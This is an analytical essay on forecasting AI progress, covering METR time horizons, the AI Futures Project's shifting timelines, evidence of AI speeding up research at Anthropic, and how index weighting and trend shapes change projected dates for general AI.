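METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve to each model's results and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. This length is the model's 50% time horizon. It refers to the time a person would need, and the model may finish much faster.

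A model's time horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR's upper limit for the 50% figure was over 20 hours, which it attributed to limited test data.

The test has too few long tasks to measure the strongest models, and METR considers values above about 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that limit in the spring of 2026.

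By then the trend had sped up. In January, METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the change, gives the old estimate as a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. In the new data, the horizon doubles every 196 days when measured since 2019, but every 89 days when measured since 2024.

### From 16 hours to a working year

Suppose an automated coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. That is 125 times a horizon of 16 hours, or just under seven doublings (2^7 = 128).

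| Doubling time | Seven doublings take | Date, counting from spring 2026 | Extra time for a three-year horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 89 days | 1.7 years | Around the end of 2027 | 5 months |
| Four months | 2.3 years | Summer 2028 | 6 months |
| 196 days | 3.8 years | Around the start of 2030 | 10 months |

The Epoch Capabilities Index supports the middle rate. The index rises 14 points a year, and a 5-point rise corresponds to one doubling of the time horizon, which implies a doubling every 4.3 months.

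On an exponential trend, the projected date depends less on the threshold than on the doubling time or the success rate. Tripling the threshold to three years adds only about six months at the middle rate, while the choice of doubling time moves the date by two years. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives Mythos Preview's horizon at 80% success as 4 hours. Starting from 4 hours instead of 16 adds two doublings, or eight months at the middle rate.

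Sixteen hours is also a lower bound. If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, each date in the table would be one doubling time earlier.

### Speed-up and revenue

The second anchor is the speed-up that programmers get from AI. A speed-up of 1 means no help, so the project's simple version extrapolates only the part above 1. If that part doubles at regular intervals, a speed-up of 1.5 becomes 2, then 3, 5 and 9. In this version, the forecaster also has to choose the speed-up that marks an automated coder, whereas the full model calculates it from its other assumptions.

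In the full model, the doublings get quicker because the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve. The forecasters set the curve's ceiling above 100% because they consider it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding tasks, as a ceiling of exactly 100% would imply.

Speed-up reflects real work more closely than a benchmark score does, but it's hard to measure. METR (2026) points out that many programmers now run several AI agents at once, which complicates any measure based on the time each task takes. Asking people is easier but less reliable. Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR gave very little weight. Framing effects,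 which are known to bias expert surveys, could affect such polls too.

Revenue, the third anchor, has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch index. If the index keeps gaining 14 points a year, revenue should grow about 8.6-fold a year. If a company with an automated coder would earn ten times what the leading companies earn now, the automated coder would be 15 points, or about 13 months, away. If the company would earn a hundred times as much, the automated coder would be just over two years away.

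Customers do have to find the work worth paying for, but revenue and the index have both risen steeply over the same few years, and any two series that do so will be correlated. Competition could also break the link, as one reader argued in the comments on the AI Futures Project's site, because rival companies with equally good models could push prices down while capability soared. Another reader argued that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from companies' pilot projects and from computing deals that suppliers finance themselves. Such revenue could keep rising for a while without any gain in capability.

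### After the automated coder

Once AI can do the programming, the pace of progress in the model depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run. The forecasters have to estimate how much taste an AI gains with each doubling of effective compute, and how much faster progress is with a top researcher's taste than with a median researcher's. They have no data comparable to METR's for either estimate.

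In December 2025, Lifland's median for the time from automated coder to superintelligence was two years, and Kokotajlo's was a year and a half. With Lifland's own settings, however, the model's median was five years. Both men had departed from the model's result because of considerations it leaves out. That's reasonable with a rough model, but it makes the published date partly a personal judgement.

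### Dates that keep moving

The project's medians have moved a long way in one year.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Median |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Around the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo), about 2030 (Lifland) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 (both) |

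The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than the project's previous model, largely because the forecasters now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. METR published its faster doubling times a month later. By the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median had come forward by over a year, and Lifland's by a similar amount. The August update, with its two new anchors, brought the dates forward only slightly.

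Then, on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI would arrive before 2028. The biggest reason was a report METR had published five days earlier.

### The report from inside Anthropic

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the 11 weeks that four METR researchers spent at Anthropic. They interviewed staff and saw internal data, including results for unreleased models. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the Epoch index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that the pace had doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3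 to 3 times. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold (80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7). Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. They then forecast the superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

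| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing speed-up per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

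The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods draw heavily on the same company's figures. If Anthropic's employees and its index both overstate progress, several of the dates will be too early.

A weakness of the February date is that it comes from unusual combinations of model settings. The forecasters ran their model many times with different settings and kept the runs that matched METR's finding, which were rare. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, the predicted date moved later.

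At the low end of METR's range, a 1.3-fold acceleration with 80% due to AI would mean that AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.24. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor between 1.15 and 1.3 for the year. The low end would therefore have surprised him very little.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports further reservations from METR. The index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier pace may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the study and has no confidence in that conclusion.

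Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defends the removal in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may well be true, but the removal means almost nobody can check the data behind an important forecast.

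### Tidy tasks and real work

Naam objects that these trends come from tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while real work is messier. OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI completes tasks of various lengths in their own research. At 80% success, Naam puts the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. The horizons predicted from the Epoch index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

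Some of this gap is expected, because METR's times are for a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

If the remaining gap stays the same size, it only delays the date. Growing from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours is a 7,500-fold increase, or about 13 doublings. At the middle rate, that takes 4.3 years from October 2026, so the one-year horizon arrives in early 2031 instead of summer 2028.

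Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would be more serious. OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts imply. If that continues, the four-month doubling time is too short for real work. But a few months is a short period, and people tend to hand over harder tasks as their tools improve, which would hold the success rate down even while the AI got better.

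The project's own scorecard showed a similar split. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. A critic quoted on Second Thoughts pointed out that the speed-up from AI had reached only 17% of its predicted level, and that benchmark scores and data-centre construction accounted for much of the 65%. One of the forecasters replied that the leading AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction.

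By November the comparison had reversed, and the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario by METR's estimate. Either AI became far more useful to researchers within nine months, or at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong. Naam's data make the second possibility hard to dismiss.

### Can the inputs keep growing?

A time-horizon trend depends on growing supplies of computing power and money. If the trend needs computing power to keep growing about 3.3-fold a year, seven doublings of the horizon would require 16 times as much computing power at the middle rate and about 90 times as much at the slowest. If American private investment kept doubling every year, by the end of the seven doublings it would reach about 5% of the country's output at the middle rate and 13% at the slowest.

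So the objection is stronger against the slow projection than against the fast one. An AI company might manage two more years of such growth, but four years are much harder to imagine. If automated coding doesn't arrive soon, the growth that drives the trend will probably weaken, and the date will slip by more than the original doubling time suggests. One of the forecasters gives this as a reason the AI Futures Project's probabilities extend so far into later years.

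Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted the basic point in February. They calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the leap from automated coding to superintelligence would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training compute and staff to delay it further, not counting any help from AI. For example, if the horizon doubles every four months for the first four doublings and every eight months for the last three, it takes 40 months to reach a working year instead of 28.

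Researchers disagree about how much of the recent acceleration came from inputs. Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain the jump to Mythos. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Both findings can be true, because a company can also spend more on experiments, data and staff. But if Imas and Garicano are right, METR's 80% is too high and the case for 2027 is considerably weaker.

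### When AI speeds up AI research

The slowdown in inputs could matter less if AI starts to do AI research. Each improvement would then help produce the next, and the trend would bend upward.

Suppose the first doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Seven doublings then take 21 months instead of 28, and infinitely many fit into 40 months. No real system can double its horizon infinitely many times, but an unlimited horizon is still a meaningful idea. People can work on a project for as long as it takes, so an AI that fully matched them would have no maximum task length. A steady exponential would never reach an unlimited horizon. The model's date for an automated coder is very sensitive to how quickly the doubling times shrink.

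Public data don't clearly show such a bend. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, including METR's time horizon. For those three, a pair of straight lines predicted best, which is consistent with a single change of pace when reasoning models arrived. The evidence for continuing acceleration comes mostly from Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate.

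Even if AI is already speeding up research, the effect might soon reach a ceiling, because research also involves waiting for experiments to run. In a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked eight experts and ten people with strong forecasting records to suppose that AI matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027, and to estimate the chance that progress would then become more than three times as fast.

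Taken at face value, Anthropic's figures are a 12-fold speed-up for employees and a 1.7-fold speed-up of overall progress. Two very different accounts of how employ
speed-ups affect progress fit these figures. In the first, 55% of research time is spent waiting, which AI can't shorten. In the second, the overall speed-up equals the employees' speed-up raised to the power 0.21, with no ceiling.

| Speed-up of employees' own work | Progress if 55% of the time is waiting | Progress with the power of 0.21 |
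| --- | --- | --- |
| 12-fold | 1.7-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 100-fold | 1.8-fold | 2.6-fold |
| 1,000-fold | 1.8-fold | 4.3-fold |

Both accounts fit current data, but in the first the acceleration is nearly over. The project would reply that an AI with better research taste would choose better experiments and learn more from each hour of computer time, so the wait for experiments would no longer set a fixed limit. This is probably the most important disagreement about the 2027 date. Those data can't resolve it, but a few more measurements like METR's could, because the two accounts' predictions diverge quickly as AI improves.

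### Slower forecasts

Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the November update but not with its confidence. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and says he wouldn't be shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that observations of past progress are noisy, and that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates dramatically change the date. The project's own medians from the past year are a good example of this.

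Cautious forecasts of AI progress have a poor recent record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress that followed. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own extrapolations for the end of 2026 were also too low. These results are a good reason to doubt forecasts that assume progress will return to its old rate. They are weaker evidence against forecasts that chips, money or waiting time will constrain progress later, because 18 months of rapid growth can't show when that will happen.

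All of the project's November dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, yet the forecasters themselves are calling for a pause. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who trusted steady trends have predicted AI's capabilities well but its politics badly. If governments or companies impose a pause, the date could be off by years even if every trend line was right.

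## One set of figures under different rules

The forecasts above put general AI, or something close to it, anywhere between 2027 and the 24th century. Part of that spread comes from different data and definitions, and much of the rest comes from different ways of calculating the date. The table compares the seven cases.

| Case | Data | What it covers | Method of combining | Threshold for general AI | Date? |
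| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson's survey | Researchers' estimates of the distance covered | About a dozen subfields, including robotics | Median, in AI Impacts' version | Human level, as each respondent imagined it | Yes |
| Stanford's vibrancy index | Papers, money, people, laws | AI activity as a whole, now by country | Weighted average of scaled indicators | None | No |
| Aggregate State of the Art index | Record scores on 8,858 benchmarks | Whatever researchers submitted, mostly vision and language | Chained rates of improvement | None | No |
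| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on dozens of benchmarks | General-purpose language models, no robotics | Latent-trait model | None | No |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Scores on nine tests | Mostly office work, coding and science in English | Weighted arithmetic mean | None | No |
| A Definition of AGI | Graded tests of ten abilities | Cognitive abilities, no physical skills | Arithmetic mean | 100%, a well-educated adult | Only if a reader extends the scores |
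| AI Futures Project | Time horizons, speed-up, revenue | Mostly software and AI research | A model with several anchors | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Yes |

Only Hanson's survey and the AI Futures Project produce a date, and both rely on judgement for the decisive step. Hanson's respondents judged how far away human level was, and the AI Futures Project's forecasters judge what an automated coder would need.

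Applying different rules to the same small set of invented scores shows how much the choice of rule matters. Comparing the seven cases can't show this, because they differ in nearly everything.

### Four subfields, seven answers

Each score is a percentage of a human reference score, and the threshold is 100%.

| Subfield | Two years ago | Now | Gain per year | Years to 100% on a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
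| Vision | 70 | 80 | 5 | 20 / 5 = 4 |
| Language | 50 | 80 | 15 | 20 / 15 = 1.3 |
| Reasoning | 20 | 60 | 20 | 40 / 20 = 2 |
| Robotics | 10 | 14 | 2 | 86 / 2 = 43 |

A forecaster has to turn these eight numbers into one date. For a straight-line projection, the forecaster always divides the distance left by the yearly gain.

| Rule | Two years ago | Now | Calculation | Years left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
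| Arithmetic mean, robotics left out | 46.7 | 73.3 | 26.7 / 13.3 | 2.0 |
| Median subfield | | | Halfway between 2 and 4 years | 3 |
| Arithmetic mean | 37.5 | 58.5 | 41.5 / 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Geometric mean | 28.9 | 48.2 | 51.8 / 9.6 | 5.4 |
| Arithmetic mean, S-shaped trend to 95% | 37.5 | 58.5 | See below | 6.1 |
| Robotics alone, S-shaped trend to 95% | 10 | 14 | See below | 25 |
| Slowest subfield | 10 | 14 | 86 / 2 | 43 |

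On an S-shaped (logistic) trend with a ceiling of 100%, the odds (the score divided by its distance from 100) grow by the same multiple every year. For the arithmetic mean, they rose from 37.5 / 62.5 = 0.6 two years ago to 58.5 / 41.5 = 1.41 now, or 1.53-fold a year. The curve never reaches 100%, so the target is 95%, which has odds of 95 / 5 = 19, or 13.5 times the present value. Growing 13.5-fold at that rate takes ln 13.5 / ln 1.53 = 6.1 years.

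For robotics, the odds rose from 0.111 to 0.163, or 1.21-fold a year. They have to grow another 117-fold, which takes 25 years.

The answers range from 2 to 43 years, although the systems are the same. Several of these rules, or close equivalents, have been used or proposed. AI Impacts used the median subfield, while Artificial Analysis and *A Definition of AGI* use arithmetic means. The OECD's suggestion of requiring level 5 on every scale is close to the rule of waiting for the slowest subfield. An index of language models leaves out robotics, and in this example that omission halves the wait compared with the average of all four.

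### Why the answers differ

The arithmetic mean reaches 100% in four years, although AI will not match people at everything by then. If each subfield stays on its own trend line, vision will be at 100%, language and reasoning at 139% each, and robotics at 22%. The mean reaches 100% because the surplus in language and reasoning offsets the shortfall in robotics.

Someone building an index could cap scores at 100%, since being better than people at language doesn't help a robot pick up a cup. The mean would then be about 80% after four years, and neither it nor the geometric mean could reach 100% until robotics did, in 43 years. Capping the scores moves the date by 39 years.

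The order of the steps can also matter. With a geometric mean, combining the scores and then extending the line gives 5.4 years, while extending each subfield's line first and then combining them gives 6.4 years. With an arithmetic mean, both orders give 4.0 years.

"The median subfield" is also ambiguous. AI Impacts took the median of the respondents' dates, which is 3 years away in this example. The median score rose from 35 to 70 in two years, and at that rate it would reach 100 in another 1.7 years.

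Whether an S-shaped trend is more cautious than a straight line depends on the starting score. The arithmetic mean would reach 95% in 3.5 years on a straight line and in 6.1 years on an S-shaped curve, which flattens near the top. An exponential trend would bring the mean to 100% in 2.4 years. Robotics, however, would reach 95% about 15 years earlier on the S-shaped curve than on a straight line, because its score of 14% is at the bottom of the curve, where growth is still speeding up.

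Two data points can't show which of these shapes is right, and many more may not either. METR's exponential and the S-shaped curves in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* both fit past time horizons reasonably well, but the exponential keeps climbing faster while the S-shaped curves flatten in the near future. Because there were so few AI models, the paper measured fit on the same ones it had used to draw the curves, so the comparison doesn't test either forecast.

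Waiting for the slowest subfield makes the date very sensitive to errors in a single test. If the true robotics score today is 13 instead of 14, the wait is 58 years, and if it is 15, the wait is 34 years. The same errors change the date given by the arithmetic mean by less than a month. A forecaster who uses the slowest subfield therefore needs a much more accurate robotics test than one who averages.

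### Adding funding and papers

Suppose that over the same two years funding for AI rose fourfold and the number of papers rose by 21%. An index builder might want to include both, since they partly reflect the effort behind the scores. The simplest way is to take an equally weighted geometric mean of the growth factors for funding, papers and performance, with the arithmetic mean of the four subfields as the measure of performance.

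- Performance: 58.5 / 37.5 = 1.56
- Funding: 4
- Papers: 1.21
- Combined: the cube root of 1.56 × 4 × 1.21, which is 1.96

An index that grows 1.96-fold in two years grows 40% a year, while performance alone grew 25% a year. The extra growth comes entirely from funding, and the builder's change to the formula didn't enable any system to do anything new.

As in the first vibrancy index, equal weights don't give equal influence. In a geometric mean, each part contributes in proportion to the logarithm of its growth. Funding therefore accounts for 69% of the index's rise, performance for 22% and papers for 9%, so the rise mostly reflects investors' spending rather than AI capability.

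The combined index also loses the threshold. Performance reaches the human level at 2.67 times its starting value (100 / 37.5), but funding and papers have no human level. If the builder kept 2.67 as the threshold anyway, the combined index would pass it in about 11 months, while performance alone, growing at 25% a year, would take 2.4 years.

The combined index can also fall while AI improves. If funding halved next year, and performance and papers kept growing at their old rates, the index would drop by 12%.

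### Using inputs to explain the index

A better use of such data is to keep them out of the index and then ask how much of its rise they explain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with training compute. Having estimated capabilities from benchmark scores alone, Ho and colleagues related them to compute with a simple equation:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA family, because the models in a generation share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168, which means that ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability, or 9 points on the Epoch index.

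They then used k to calculate b for each frontier model, and found that b rose by about 0.3 units a year. The capability of record-setting models rose by 0.55 units a year, so better algorithms account for a little over half of the rise and more compute for the remaining 0.25 units.

This lets a forecaster estimate what would happen if conditions changed, which a combined index can't do. If developers stopped increasing their training compute, the estimate implies that capability would keep rising by about 0.3 units a year, or 7 index points instead of 13. An index that includes compute would slow by definition, whatever happened to the models.

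The split is very uncertain. The three LLaMA generations give quite different values of k, and estimates of progress at fixed compute range from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year. The calculation also assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate if compute stopped growing, although researchers need compute to test their ideas. But readers can see these weaknesses and dispute them. If the builders had included compute in the index, their choice of weight would have settled the split in advance.

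Funding and papers could enter an index in the same way. Its builder could test whether a rise in funding precedes a rise in performance by one or two years, and use the result to set funding's weight. Douglas and Verstyuk's production function is an attempt of this kind and has all the difficulties described earlier.

### Varying the weights

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes it as a basic weakness of the field that too few predictions have come due for anyone to know which methods work. It recommends sensitivity analyses and systematic comparison of predictions with outcomes. The experts whom Gruetzemacher and colleagues consulted in 2020 had already put validating forecasts among their highest priorities. The builder of an index can run some of these checks long before general AI arrives.

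The easiest is to change the weights and see how far the date moves. In the invented example, this is what happens to the arithmetic mean when robotics gets a different weight and the other three subfields share the rest equally:

| Weight of robotics | Years left |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 2.7 |
| 25% | 4.0 |
| 50% | 7.3 |
| 75% | 14.7 |
| 100% | 43 |

If the builder considers any weight between 10% and 50% defensible, an honest forecast is "between three and seven years", even before accounting for uncertainty in the scores or the shape of the trend.

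Ho and colleagues ran a version of this check by dropping benchmarks at random. The trend ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units a year, so a gain of one unit takes between 1.6 and 2.3 years. That is a respectable result for the index. However, random dropping only shows how much the trend depends on particular benchmarks in the collection, and the collection contains no robotics.

Builders sometimes check instead whether the ranking of models stays the same, which is a much weaker test. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) describes a related study of a price index built from benchmark scores. Removing the benchmarks that models may have seen in training left the ranking practically unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.998. But the index's trend moved by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6 in yearly growth. An index can therefore be very reliable for choosing a model and still project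 the wrong date.

Even the ranking of two models can depend on the index when they are close. In *AI #195*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch index but trails it by three points on the Artificial Analysis index.

### Hiding the last years

A stronger check is to hide the most recent results, forecast them from the earlier ones, and compare. This can be done by hand with the record scores that Epoch AI publishes. Each row of the next table shows a straight line fitted only to record-setting models up to a certain date and extended to 9 June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 set a record of 162.5.

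| Last model included | Models used | Points per year | Forecast for June 2026 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 5, starting with GPT-4 | 2.3 | 133.2 | 29.3 too low |
| o1, December 2024 | 2 reasoning models | 22.9 | 176.5 | 14.0 too high |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 3 reasoning models | 14.5 | 162.6 | 0.1 too high |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 reasoning models | 14.0 | 162.0 | 0.4 too low |

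The line from August 2025 predicted later records very well. It missed the next seven, set by June 2026, by about one point on average, which is less than a month of progress. Its first large error came with Claude Fable 5.2, 15 months after the last model used to draw it.

A straight line worked well between two changes in how developers build models, but badly across a change such as the arrival of reasoning models. The data up to June 2024 would not have shown a forecaster whether such a change was coming.

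This test makes the index look better than it should, for two reasons. Leaving out the older models from December 2024 onwards relies on some hindsight, since a forecaster at the time couldn't be sure that reasoning models would follow a trend of their own. The scores are also the recalculated ones from September 2026, not those a forecaster would have seen in 2025. A fair test would rebuild the index using only the benchmark results available on the cut-off date.

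Epoch AI did this more thoroughly in its comparison of curves on four measures, mentioned in the previous section. It tried eight trend shapes, from a single straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity on a definite date. For its own index, it fitted each shape to the data up to June 2024 and forecast everything that came later, then added one more result and repeated the process. It had decided beforehand to judge the shapes mainly by their errors over the next six months.

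The pair of straight lines that did best on three of the measures was only slightly better than several curves that keep accelerating, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise rate of growth. The choice of curve greatly affects the projected date. A straight line and a hyperbola can give nearly the same forecast for the next six months, but the hyperbola can then reach any threshold within a few years while the straight line takes decades.

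The fourth measure, based on WeirdML's unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained for such conditions. The three measures that did accelerate consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily train models on them. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

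### Hiding a whole test

A builder can hide one of the tests, rather than some of the years, and check whether the rest of the index predicts the scores on that test. This is closer to what a forecaster of general AI needs, because an index is supposed to indicate abilities that it doesn't measure directly.

Zhu used twelve benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, four of which imitate paid professional work, such as customer service for a bank. Zhu took the 96 model configurations (each one model at one effort setting) with results on all twelve, hid the results for each of the four in turn, and predicted them from the other eleven.

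| What the prediction used | Share of the variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three underlying abilities estimated from those eleven | 81% |

A plain average provides most of the predictive power, which supports the use of a single index. The three abilities add a little, though the advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees. Prediction reaches 46% without any test results, simply because newer models tend to be better, which is a reason for caution.

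The test was also fairly easy, because when Zhu hid one of the professional benchmarks, the other three stayed in. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test. All twelve benchmarks are for language models, so they can't show how well an index predicts a very different ability, such as robotics. In the invented example, robotics rose by 4 points in two years while the average of vision, language and reasoning rose by 27.

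### Fixing the threshold first

A forecaster who has already seen the data can choose a threshold that gives a convenient date, perhaps without noticing. On its S-shaped trend, the arithmetic mean reaches 90% in 4.3 years, 95% in 6.1, and 99% in 10.0. Any of these thresholds could be described as "about human level". Forecasters can prevent this by publishing their threshold before they see the data.

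Zhu, for example, set four hypotheses and their numerical thresholds for success before the analysis. The main underlying ability accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and one hypothesis was that much of this merely reflected newer models being better across the board. If so, removing the effect of release date should lower the share by at least 15 percentage points. It fell by 14.9 points, so Zhu reported the test as failed.

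Counting each model once, instead of once per effort setting, would have given a drop of 24.1 points, enough to pass. The uncertainty was so large (from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7) that missing the threshold by a tenth of a point is not statistically meaningful. But a researcher free to pick the version afterwards could have reported a success without readers knowing. In Zhu's other failed test, the professional benchmarks didn't form a separate ability.

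A question about an index that its makers keep revising also needs a rule for changes to the scale. *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, is settled by the highest score that Epoch AI reports by 31 December 2026, on whatever version of the index is then official. If the meaning of the scores has changed, the person who settles the question may convert them to the old scale or declare the result ambiguous. In one snapshot, traders gave a 29% chance to the range from 170 to 175, which includes Claude Fable 5.2's record, and a 33% chance to a higher score.

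In late 2025, Ho and colleagues extended their trend to 4.4 units in October 2028, which is about 192 on the Epoch index. They converted this to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their trend line passes through roughly 166 in November 2026, so the actual record of 174 is about seven months ahead of it.
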